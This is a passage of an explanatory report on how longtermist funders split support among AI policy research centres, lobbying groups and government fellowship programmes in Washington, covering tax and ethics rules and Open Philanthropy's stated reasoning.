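# How longtermist-funded AI policy groups in Washington divided research, advocacy and staff placement

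## The organisations, their funders and the three kinds of work

Since 2019, a small group of donors has funded a large share of Washington policy work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They support university centres and think tanks that write analysis, groups that lobby Congress, and fellowships that place technical specialists in government offices. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

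Much of this giving began from longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defined in a Publishers Weekly interview, *Future People Count* (2022), as the belief that changing the distant future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made now may decide how they live or whether they live at all. A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all those future lives, so longtermists give heavy weight to such disasters even when they think them unlikely.

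AI was one possible cause. Luke Muehlhauser oversaw AI governance grants at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His 2020 post about them, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, placed AI in the organisation's "longtermism-motivated portfolio". His concern was "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy explained why this led it to policy in the write-up of an early grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI. Their actions could do great good or harm depending on details that were hard to foresee, so it thought good advice for officials was worth funding.

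"Longtermist" describes the funders' motive and is a poor guide to what the recipients believe. Muehlhauser wrote that he would support useful work whether or not the people doing it had any interest in transformative AI. An analyst funded to count Chinese chip factories may have no opinion about the far future. Open Philanthropy also uses the word less than it once did. One of its teams was called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", after the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. That team now has "Global Catastrophic Risks" in its name.

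### Who pays

Open Philanthropy's staff look for organisations worth supporting and recommend grants to them. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays many of those grants. One grant can therefore appear under two names, in Good Ventures' tax return and in Open Philanthropy's database, and adding the two sources together can count it twice. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, dates the arrangement to its own partnership with Good Ventures, from which Open Philanthropy emerged as an independent organisation in June 2017.

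In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped the couple give away over $4 billion. AI is one of its more than a dozen causes, which also include malaria and the treatment of farm animals. It said it had stayed separate from Good Ventures because it always meant to advise other donors too, and in 2024 it directed over $100 million from them.

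The smaller donors are a mixed group:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, makes grants and also lobbies in its own name.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on where to give.
- Founders Pledge does similar work for entrepreneurs who promise part of the proceeds when they sell their companies, and makes grants of its own. One of them, Founders Pledge reports, put $100,000 into polling and communications at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

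These donors make their decisions separately and do not always agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group to which Open Philanthropy has listed no grant. But the donors have some ties, and Coefficient Giving gave Longview some of its early operating money. Some also fund the same work. RAND, the large research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Tallinn, Longview and Founders Pledge among the supporters of the division that houses its AI centres. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures represent largely the same money, so these five names amount to four funders. They may have conferred, or they may have had similar worries and read the same reports.

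### Analysis, persuasion and people

Analysis produces written findings, such as reports, datasets, briefings and committee testimony, for officials, congressional aides, journalists and other researchers. These take months to write and may not be used until years later. The clearest example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Georgetown promised "nonpartisan analysis and advice" in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, and by 2021 CSET counted more than 50 full-time staff and more than 120 reports.

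Advocates seek decisions from people with power, such as a senator's agreement to sponsor a bill or a committee's agreement to change one. Their audience is narrow, mostly members of Congress and their aides, though some groups also rouse voters to press them. Advocates have to follow the legislative calendar, because even a good argument is of little use after the vote.

Placement programmes supply specialists to offices that had none. A fellowship lasts a year or two, but its backers hope it will lead to a career. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains experts in AI and biosecurity and places them in federal offices and think tanks, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. TechCongress, an older programme, sends technologists to Congress. Impala's data profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists the TechCongress Foundation among the recipients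 of Horizon's grants, so the two are not simply rivals.

As a hypothetical example of how the work might fit together, suppose an analyst at a research centre thinks AI companies should have to tell the federal government when somebody steals a model, meaning the file of numbers that a thief could run as a private copy. She spends most of a year interviewing security engineers, reading the breach-reporting rules for banks and pipelines, and writing a forty-page paper. The paper, which a few hundred people read, recommends that companies report such thefts to the Department of Commerce within three days.

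Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so an advocate cuts a forty-page report to one page, adds a paragraph of draft law, and meets for twenty-five minutes with a senator's aide who handles technology, trade and agriculture. The aide asks who will object, whether the other party could accept the idea, and whether any company will endorse it, none of which the report covered. Two weeks later the advocate returns with answers, and the senator agrees to put the idea into a larger bill.

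An engineer on a fellowship in the committee's office then writes the bill's text, and narrows the draft definition of theft after seeing that it would cover every lost laptop. If the bill passes, an official at Commerce writes the regulation and decides what counts as a model. That official may have entered government through a fellowship five years earlier and may know the original report well. If not, the rule could end up very different from what the report's author had in mind.

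Foundations have funded similar work before. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year. This is a good precedent for the belief that donor-funded research can lead to legislation, but a weaker one for dividing the labour, because Carter worked on the report, briefed the senators and helped draft their bill.

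Several of the Washington organisations do more than one kind of work. CSET's founding goals, as Open Philanthropy listed them, included training staff and students for policy jobs. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift in April 2023 that RAND's president split between a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. Research and advocacy are even harder to separate. According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), its AI centre exists both to provide evidence and "to shape policies". Advocacy groups also try to shape policies, but they use different methods and commit to a position beforehand.

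### The main organisations

The table gives each organisation's main work and any secondary work. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, which may lobby freely. "Chief funder" means the largest donor identified in public sources, which vary in quality. CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder. For Horizon, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists Good Ventures first among 11 grantmakers. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces the text of a two-year Open Philanthropy grant to that think tank. The entries for advocacy groups are the least certain, because donors do not publish all their gifts for advocacy.

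| Organisation | Founding year | Main work | Second job | Legal form | Chief funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Analysis | People | Part of Georgetown University, a 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND's AI work | 1948 (RAND); 2023 (fellowships and research fund) | Analysis | People | 501(c)(3) | Several donors, including Open Philanthropy |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | Analysis | – | 501(c)(3) | Broad mix; Open Philanthropy for some AI work |
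| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Analysis | People | 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | 2022 | People | – | 501(c)(3) | Good Ventures |
| TechCongress | 2015 | People | – | 501(c)(3) | Several foundations |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 (closed 2025) | Persuasion | Analysis | 501(c)(4) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | Persuasion | – | 501(c)(4) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
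| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Persuasion | Analysis | 501(c)(4) | Good Ventures |
| Encode | 2020 | Persuasion | – | 501(c)(4) | Future of Life Institute |

The four advocacy groups differ in their aims. The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on both present-day and catastrophic harms and has its own research staff. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, concentrates on national security and the control of AI chips. Encode began as a youth movement and is active in state capitals and in Washington.

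### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- January 2019: Open Philanthropy recommends $55 million over five years to launch CSET under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation.
- 2020: Muehlhauser publishes his overview of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants.
- 2021: Open Philanthropy enlarges its support, which takes CSET's total funds past $100 million for 2019 to 2025.
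- 2022: Open Philanthropy pays for the first fellows of what becomes Horizon. In July, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), Matheny takes over RAND after a period in the White House.
- 2023: Open Philanthropy makes its April gift to RAND. The Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation all start up.
- October 2023: Politico publishes *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which brings the fellowships and their funding to wide notice.
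- 2025: The Center for AI Policy runs out of money and closes.
- October 2025: RAND merges two centres, on technology policy and on biological threats, into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Open Philanthropy renames its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", though Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) adds that the vast majority of the work still aims at catastrophic risk.
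- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- January 2026: Coefficient Giving closes a call for AI governance projects. *Request for Proposals* invited research, training programmes and general support for organisations.
- March 2026: RAND (2026) appoints Matan Chorev, a national security specialist, to lead the division that houses its AI centres.
- 2026: Another donor pool appears. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces early-stage grants for technical safety and governance.

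### Planned, coordinated, and where it failed

The most direct evidence of whether the funders planned this division of labour is what they wrote at the time, though public posts give a selective account of private reasoning. Some of the split would have appeared without a plan, because under tax law a charity that wants to lobby heavily needs a separate organisation to do it.

Evidence on whether the parts worked together once they existed is scattered. Grant databases, tax returns and lobbying reports show who paid whom, and placement records show where the fellows went. These records can establish a shared donor or a shared career path, but not what people said to each other. Reporters have obtained emails and interviews that give more direct evidence, although a reporter looking for a network is unlikely to write up the connections that turned out not to exist. Following a single policy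 from the first paper to the final rule also helps to show who did what, and in which order. Export controls on AI chips are the best candidate.

Staff counts alone cannot establish where the arrangement failed, because they can show that one kind of work had several times as many people as another but not what the right ratio would have been. The people who ran advocacy groups have written at length about why the money ran short. They know more about this than any outsider, but they also have the most reason to blame the funders.

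## What the law allows each kind of organisation to do

The tax rules that separate charities from advocacy groups depend on the definition of "lobbying", which is narrower in law than in everyday use. Lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation, either by giving legislators and their staff a view on it (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to contact them (grassroots lobbying). Asking the Department of Commerce to tighten an export rule does not count, because a regulation is not legislation. A speech arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe does not count either. A charity can do both as often as it likes without risking its tax status, because the limits apply only when it tries to get a particular bill passed or defeated.

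### Private foundations

Good Ventures is a private foundation, meaning a charity whose money comes from one family or a few donors. Private foundations face stricter rules than charities with wider support, including separate federal taxes on lobbying that in practice work as a ban. Under Section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation owes 20% of whatever it spends on lobbying, and any manager who knowingly approved the spending owes a further 5%, up to a fixed maximum. If the foundation does not then put the matter right, it owes another 100% of the amount spent.

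A good deal of Washington policy work depends on an exception in the lobbying rules for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Under the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990), a nonpartisan report can still endorse or oppose a bill, provided it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The publisher must not send it only to people on one side, and the report may not directly urge readers to contact their representatives. The analyst in the earlier example could therefore end her forty-page report on model theft by recommending a bill, and a foundation could fund the whole report. The advocate's one-page version would probably not qualify, because it leaves out the counterarguments.

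A separate exception covers technical advice to a committee that has asked for it in writing, but a request from a single member is not enough.

A foundation can also support a charity that lobbies, so long as it does not earmark its money for lobbying. It can give general support freely, but a grant for a specific project cannot exceed the part of the budget that is not lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $150,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $850,000. To give to a 501(c)(4), a foundation must investigate the group beforehand, obtain a written promise that none of the money will go on lobbying, and collect reports on how the group spent it. Any foundation money that reached Americans for Responsible Innovation would have come on those terms, so it could have paid for the group's research staff but not for its lobbyists.

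These limits don't apply to a foundation's funders when they spend their own money. Moskovitz and Tuna, like anyone else, can personally give money to a lobbying group.

### Charities and the 501(h) formula

Other 501(c)(3) charities, which include most of the research centres and fellowships, may lobby a little. Under the default rule, which dates from 1934, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. There is still little guidance on what "substantial" means, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption. It then owes 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knew this was the likely result owe another 5%. A cautious lawyer will tell a charity in this position to stay well below any level that might count as substantial.

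In 1976 Congress offered charities an alternative, section 501(h), which replaces the vague test with arithmetic. A charity opts in by filing a short form. Its limit then depends on what it spends each year on its charitable purposes, and that includes nearly everything except investment management, unrelated business and some fundraising, as the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the bands. For a charity that spends $10 million a year, they work out as follows:

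- 20% of the first $500,000 is $100,000.
- 15% of the next $500,000 is $75,000.
- 10% of the next $500,000 is $50,000.
- 5% of the remaining $8.5 million is $425,000.

The charity may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying. MultiState, a government affairs firm, says in its guide that at most a quarter of the limit may go on grassroots lobbying, which here is $162,500. The limit cannot exceed $1 million, whatever the charity's size. A charity reaches that cap at $17 million of spending, because it is allowed $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and 5% of the other $15.5 million, or $775,000.

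| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Grassroots limit | Lobbying limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | $162,500 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 1% |

A charity that goes over the limit in a single year pays a tax of 25% on the excess, so the $10 million charity would owe $37,500 if it spent $800,000 on lobbying. A charity loses its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of what the formula allowed for that period.

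The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. Ten unconnected charities that each spend $1 million a year could together spend $1.75 million of it on lobbying, while one charity of the same total size could spend only $650,000. Setting up ten charities under one board would not raise the limit, because the law counts affiliates together. Congress has never adjusted the $1 million cap for inflation, and $1 million in 1976 bought what more than $5 million buys now. A large research organisation that is a charity cannot lobby on the scale of a technology company.

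### Advocacy groups and the lost deduction

A 501(c)(4) may spend its whole budget on lobbying if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), it may also take some part in elections if this is not its main activity, while charities may take no part at all. When the Supreme Court upheld the limits on lobbying by charities in *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), it noted that a charity could keep receiving tax-deductible gifts and still lobby through a 501(c)(4) with separate accounts. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund have this arrangement.

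Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). By contrast, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 can deduct all but the first $25,000, because rules that took effect this year exclude gifts up to 0.5% of income. Each deductible dollar saves a top-rate taxpayer at most 35 cents in federal tax, so deducting $975,000 saves $341,250 and the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, about a third less than the charity receives. The gap was slightly wider before 2026, when each deductible dollar saved up to 37 cents and the deduction covered the first 0.5% of income too.

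A one-third discount gives donors a real reason to prefer research, but a donor who thought a dollar of lobbying did twice as much good as a dollar of research should still pay for the lobbying. Money already in a foundation is different, because the donors took their deduction when they put it there and cannot take it back to spend on lobbying. How much donors can spend on lobbying therefore depends largely on how much of their fortune they moved into a foundation before they took an interest in a bill.

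### A university centre and RAND

CSET has no lobbying allowance of its own because it is part of Georgetown. The university spends far more than $17 million a year, so if it uses the 501(h) formula, a single $1 million allowance has to cover all its lobbying, on everything from student aid to medical research. If it does not use the formula, the vague test applies to the university as a whole. A centre director who lobbied for an AI bill would therefore use up the university's allowance or risk its tax status for the sake of one department. This is why universities usually send their requests to Congress through a government relations office.

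RAND is also a charity with the same $1 million ceiling, and it has further reason for caution because it operates federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which do long-term research for a sponsoring agency such as the Air Force. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's contracting rules, gives these centres access to sensitive plans and data that ordinary contractors do not see. In exchange, the operator must be objective and independent, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It also cannot charge lobbying to its government contracts.

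These clauses do not forbid RAND to lobby with private donations, because donations are not contract money. But RAND also signs the contracts, so if it campaigned for an AI bill that the Pentagon opposed, it would risk straining relations with its largest group of customers. Becoming a 501(c)(4) would not solve the problem, because a 501(c)(4) that lobbies may not receive federal grants. A separate advocacy group has no such government contracts or grants to protect.

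### Lending staff to a federal agency

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets outside bodies lend their staff to federal agencies. An assignment goes through these steps:

1. The lender has to be eligible. Universities and state, local and tribal governments qualify, as do FFRDCs on a list that the National Science Foundation keeps. A nonprofit needs a certificate from a federal agency, which checks its founding documents, its tax status and whether advice, research or training for governments or universities is one of its main functions. Companies do not qualify.
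2. The person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position, according to the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the online text of the regulation.
3. The agency, the lender and the employee sign an agreement on duties, pay and conflicts of interest. They need nobody else's approval.
4. The employee starts work, for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. The agency either gives the person a temporary federal appointment or takes them "on detail", which means that they remain the lender's employee.
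5. Either side can end the assignment at any time. It ends automatically if the person leaves the lender.

These rules suit a university or RAND better than a fellowship, because a professor has usually been on the payroll for years, while a new fellow may have to wait out the 90 days. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, also warns in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the programme is "not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes", and that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people on loan. This conflicts with the aim of the placement programmes, though a former fellow can still apply for an ordinary vacancy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resouces for Federal Managers* (2023) covers another route, Schedule A(r), under which the agency hires the fellow itself for a limited term.

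An agency pays its own appointees. For a detail, the lender keeps paying the salary, and the agency may refund all, some or none of it under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined four departments and agencies in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). All four used only details, and they usually refunded all or most of the cost. NASA began asking lenders to bear at least 10% in 2008 but stopped in 2010 because most universities could not afford it. A nonprofit with a grant to cover salaries can lend an agency an expert at no cost to the agency, which most lenders cannot do.

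People on detail fall under many of the same ethics laws as federal employees. They may not represent outside parties before the government, and they face limits on contacting their old agency afterwards. Section 208 of the criminal code also forbids them to work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of the organisation that lent them.

Section 208 covers financial interests, so it is poorly suited to the worry about donors with a cause. Suppose a nonprofit's employee, on detail at Commerce, drafts reporting rules for AI companies. She must step aside if the nonprofit hopes to win the contract to run the reporting system, but not if it only believes the rules would prevent a catastrophe. The rule also usually excludes the interests of a donor who pays the nonprofit but doesn't employ her. This gap was relevant in early 2023, when Senator Chuck Grassley questioned ten federal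 bodies about fellows on loan from the Federation of American Scientists. The financial interests belonged to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who gave money to the federation but was not the one lending the fellows. Grassley alleged possible conflicts over technology spending, as COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* recounts.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because no central list of assignments exists. Each agency keeps its own agreements and does not have to send them to OPM. GAO found that the Energy Department counted 53 incoming staff from fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, while OPM's database listed one. The Defense Department could not say whether some of its components had any. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM refused, calling this an unnecessary burden, and most recently said in its *GAO-IG Act Reporting for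 Budget Fiscal Year 2026* that it plans no corrective action. *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of the Act, proposes fuller public reporting for senior assignments. For now, anyone who wants names has to ask agency by agency, as Senator Ted Cruz did in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

### Fellows in Congress

Several press reports say that the IPA also lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes this claim about Horizon. Politico did the same in 2023, writing that the Act covers "fellows working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", as quoted in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

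Politico's wording looks wrong for the offices that matter here. The U.S. Code's list of bodies that may receive staff under the Act includes executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it would be a stretch to call a senator's office similar to the Botanic Garden, which is on the list, and neither chamber relies on that argument in its own guidance on fellows. Politico's wording is accurate for an analyst on loan to the Library of Congress, which is on Capitol Hill.

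In 1977 the House forbade members to keep "unofficial office accounts", after a commission concluded that private parties should not pay for the House's official business. The ban extends to free labour, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for congressional fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. An organisation unconnected with the office must run the programme. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows with them.

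The House Ethics Committee says that a fellow should have no duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, beyond widening the fellow's own knowledge. In one of its examples, a scientist paid by her pharmaceutical company may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on bills that would directly benefit the company.

The House guidance on work that benefits a fellow's sponsor is easy to apply to a drug company but much harder to apply to Horizon. "Benefit" is not confined to money, so read strictly, the guidance means a fellow should avoid any bill the sponsor wants passed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, took roughly that view and called placing AI fellows a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals and that it does not screen applicants for their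 views. If so, a fellow who works on an AI bill gives Horizon nothing that it wanted. But the reply covers only the sponsor, and the critics are at least as worried about the sponsor's donors. The manual does not mention donors, and the House has not settled the point, though it could.

Enforcement is also weak. The House Ethics Committee concedes that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, and the responsibility falls on the member. POGO found that the House collects no forms on fellows with outside pay.

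The Senate has a similar educational test but keeps better records. The supervising senator decides whether a programme meets the test, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual*, anyone who works full-time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. When an outsider pays someone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who is paying and how much. The reports are due when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves, but people who work less than eight hours a week are exempt. Researchers can use these reports to trace a Senate fellow's pay to the sponsor, but not to the sponsor's donors.

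### What the law left to the donors

The ethics rules give a placement programme good reason to stay out of lobbying, since a sponsor that was lobbying for a bill would make every fellow's assignment suspect. No comparable rule keeps research and placement apart, and universities and research centres are even natural lenders of staff under the IPA. The earlier table fits this pattern: three of the research centres also place staff, while none of the four 501(c)(4) groups does. Someone could have planned this division of work, but the rules would have led to much the same result without a plan.

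No statute fixes how donors divide their money between research and advocacy. Foundations may give general support to charities that lobby, individuals may give as much as they like to a 501(c)(4), and a mid-sized charity can lawfully spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on lobbying. For a charity that spends $10 million a year, the limit is at least $650,000, so the tax code would not explain a report of no lobbying.

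## What the funders wrote about their plans

A funder can end up paying for research, lobbying and fellowships without planning to, by approving good applicants in each. If the split was planned, the funder should have named a job before paying anyone to do it, given that job as the reason for the grant, and stepped in later if nobody was doing it. The dates of the funder's statements matter because anyone can write a tidy account of how the parts fit together once they exist. Nearly all the relevant texts come from Open Philanthropy.

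### The early texts and the case for CSET

The earliest texts contain little about which groups would do what. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), lists what a philanthropist could fund: technical research on making AI systems reliable, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education related to such research. The list includes neither lobbying nor placing staff in government. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same main title, that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He wanted to move quickly to "lay the groundwork for informed, effective giving", so he had chosen the cause before he knew what to fund. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, an early talk about Open Philanthropy's work,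 Daniel Dewey conceded that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but said it at least gave the team something to measure.

Open Philanthropy gave a much more definite reason for funding CSET in 2019. It wrote that the grant would address the lack of good advice for policymakers, which it called "one of the most important gaps we're aware of in this cause". It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents, or about dangers such as an arms race that no single party intends. CSET would supply the missing advice, so for the research centre, at least, the funder chose the job before making the grant.

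But the argument also depends heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy thought that he combined government experience with attention to risk "to a unique degree", and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It called the grant the best chance it could expect for some time. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had a gap in mind and acted when it found somebody who could fill it. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another three years of general support, so by then it valued the centre apart from its founder. Its write-up of an earlier grant that year describes CSET as a think tank that Open Philanthropy had "incubated". CSET's founding goals included training people for government, so nobody seems to have meant it to do only research.

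### Muehlhauser's 2020 post

In 2020 Muehlhauser divided AI governance work in two. Research would work out what good governance looks like, and "practice and influence" would get companies and governments to adopt it. This is close to the split between analysis and persuasion that later appeared in Washington. When he described what Open Philanthropy actually funded, though, he used four headings:

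- Research on how AI may develop and which policy goals would help. His example was GovAI, a research group then at Oxford.
- Research and advocacy for the goals he had already come to believe in, such as better ways of gaining confidence in how an advanced AI system will behave.
- Field-building, which covered scholarships, careers advice and, again, GovAI.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, from groups such as CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

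These headings sort the work by purpose, and one organisation can fall under several. Advocacy and research share a heading, and both examples Muehlhauser gave there are written reports. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, was the lead author of one. A report by someone the Pentagon knows well is a form of persuasion, but it is very different from a lobbying campaign.

A footnote to the post lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance: one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and seventeen in 2020. None went to a group that existed mainly to lobby Congress. The closest is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns and goes to court. Muehlhauser explained that annual spending varied depending on staff time and "especially on which opportunities happen to be available".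 He also estimated how much of each grant had gone to governance, but called the figures guesses that played no official part in budgeting. Since Open Philanthropy had no official tally for governance as a whole, it is unlikely to have had quotas for research and advocacy within it.

Muehlhauser wrote that stories like that of the Nunn-Lugar Act "help inspire and inform" Open Philanthropy's grants. By 2013 the Act's programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. In a footnote, Muehlhauser said he meant the Act only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and that he was not proposing arms control for AI.

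Carter's part in every stage is one reason to doubt the episode as a model for dividing the work. Another is that the report succeeded partly because it reached people who were ready for it. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. But in Carter's account, which Muehlhauser quotes, the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Three of them stayed after the meeting and drafted the legislation with him. A funder could conclude that it needs informed staff in Senate offices before the report comes out, which is roughly the case for a fellowship. Muehlhauser did not draw that lesson in the post, which he published nearly two years after the CSET grant, so the precedent probably gave Open Philanthropy more encouragement than guidance.

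### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser gave a more specific reason for where the money went. In 2020 he had no concrete list of intermediate goals, meaning nearer policy aims, such as a licensing law or an export control, that people expect to improve the long-run outcome. He had no list because he often could not tell whether achieving such a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He called this "sign uncertainty", as in plus and minus signs.

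Muehlhauser used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how a risk of harm reduces a grant's expected benefit. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. The second has the same 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The possibility of harm halves the expected benefit even though success is twice as likely as harm. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few huge successes. That approach can succeed when many grants achieve nothing, but it leaves room for far fewer grants that do harm.

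His example extends easily to lobbying, which it does not mention. Suppose the riskier grant pays for a campaign to pass a bill. The campaign has a 60% chance of success, and the bill, once law, is twice as likely to help as to harm, which gives the same odds as before. The funder could fund the campaign at once, or it could first spend $500,000 on a study of whether the bill would help and fund the campaign only if the study finds that it would.

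| Approach | Expected benefit | Average cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign at once | 20 units | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Study that is always right, then campaign if the answer is yes | 40 units | $1.17 million | $29,200 |
| Study that is right 70% of the time, then campaign if the answer is yes | 22 units | $1.07 million | $48,500 |
| Campaign at once for a bill that the funder knows will help | 60 units | $1 million | $16,700 |

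A reliable study doubles the expected benefit, because the funder doesn't campaign for a bill the study finds harmful and so saves the $1 million. Training people has a similar advantage, since a fellow who learns how Congress works can later support a good bill or help stop a bad one. A campaign for a single bill wastes money, or even does harm, if the bill turns out to be a mistake.

The advantage of research shrinks quickly as its reliability falls. Campaigning after a study that is right 70% of the time is hardly better than campaigning without one. Research also has no advantage once the funder is confident about the bill, because more study would only add cost. So a funder who takes seriously the uncertainty over whether a bill would help or harm should begin with research and people, then move money into advocacy as its goals become clearer.

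Research can backfire too. In its 2019 case for CSET, Open Philanthropy worried that regulation of AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might prompt such regulation just by drawing attention to AI and security. It made the grant anyway, trusting CSET to communicate carefully. Open Philanthropy had already expressed this fear of doing harm nearly two years before Muehlhauser explained it, so he did not invent it afterwards to justify a pattern of grants.

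The tax rules also favored research, since Good Ventures could pay for a study but could not earmark money for a campaign. Muehlhauser's post discusses only the uncertainty, and the grants would look much the same whether that or the tax rules mattered more.

### Careers for a later "crunch time"

In July 2021 Muehlhauser wrote more frankly, in a personal capacity, for readers who already knew about longtermism. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* is the nearest thing to a published strategy. He said that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he traced this to three bottlenecks:

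- Few people were sympathetic to longtermism. He guessed a few thousand in the world, of whom only a small number had the skills for AI governance. The vast majority of the governance grants had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the outlook.
- Nobody knew which intermediate goals to pursue. If Open Philanthropy had known, it could have paid anyone who was pursuing them well, longtermist or not. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he found little agreement even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer.
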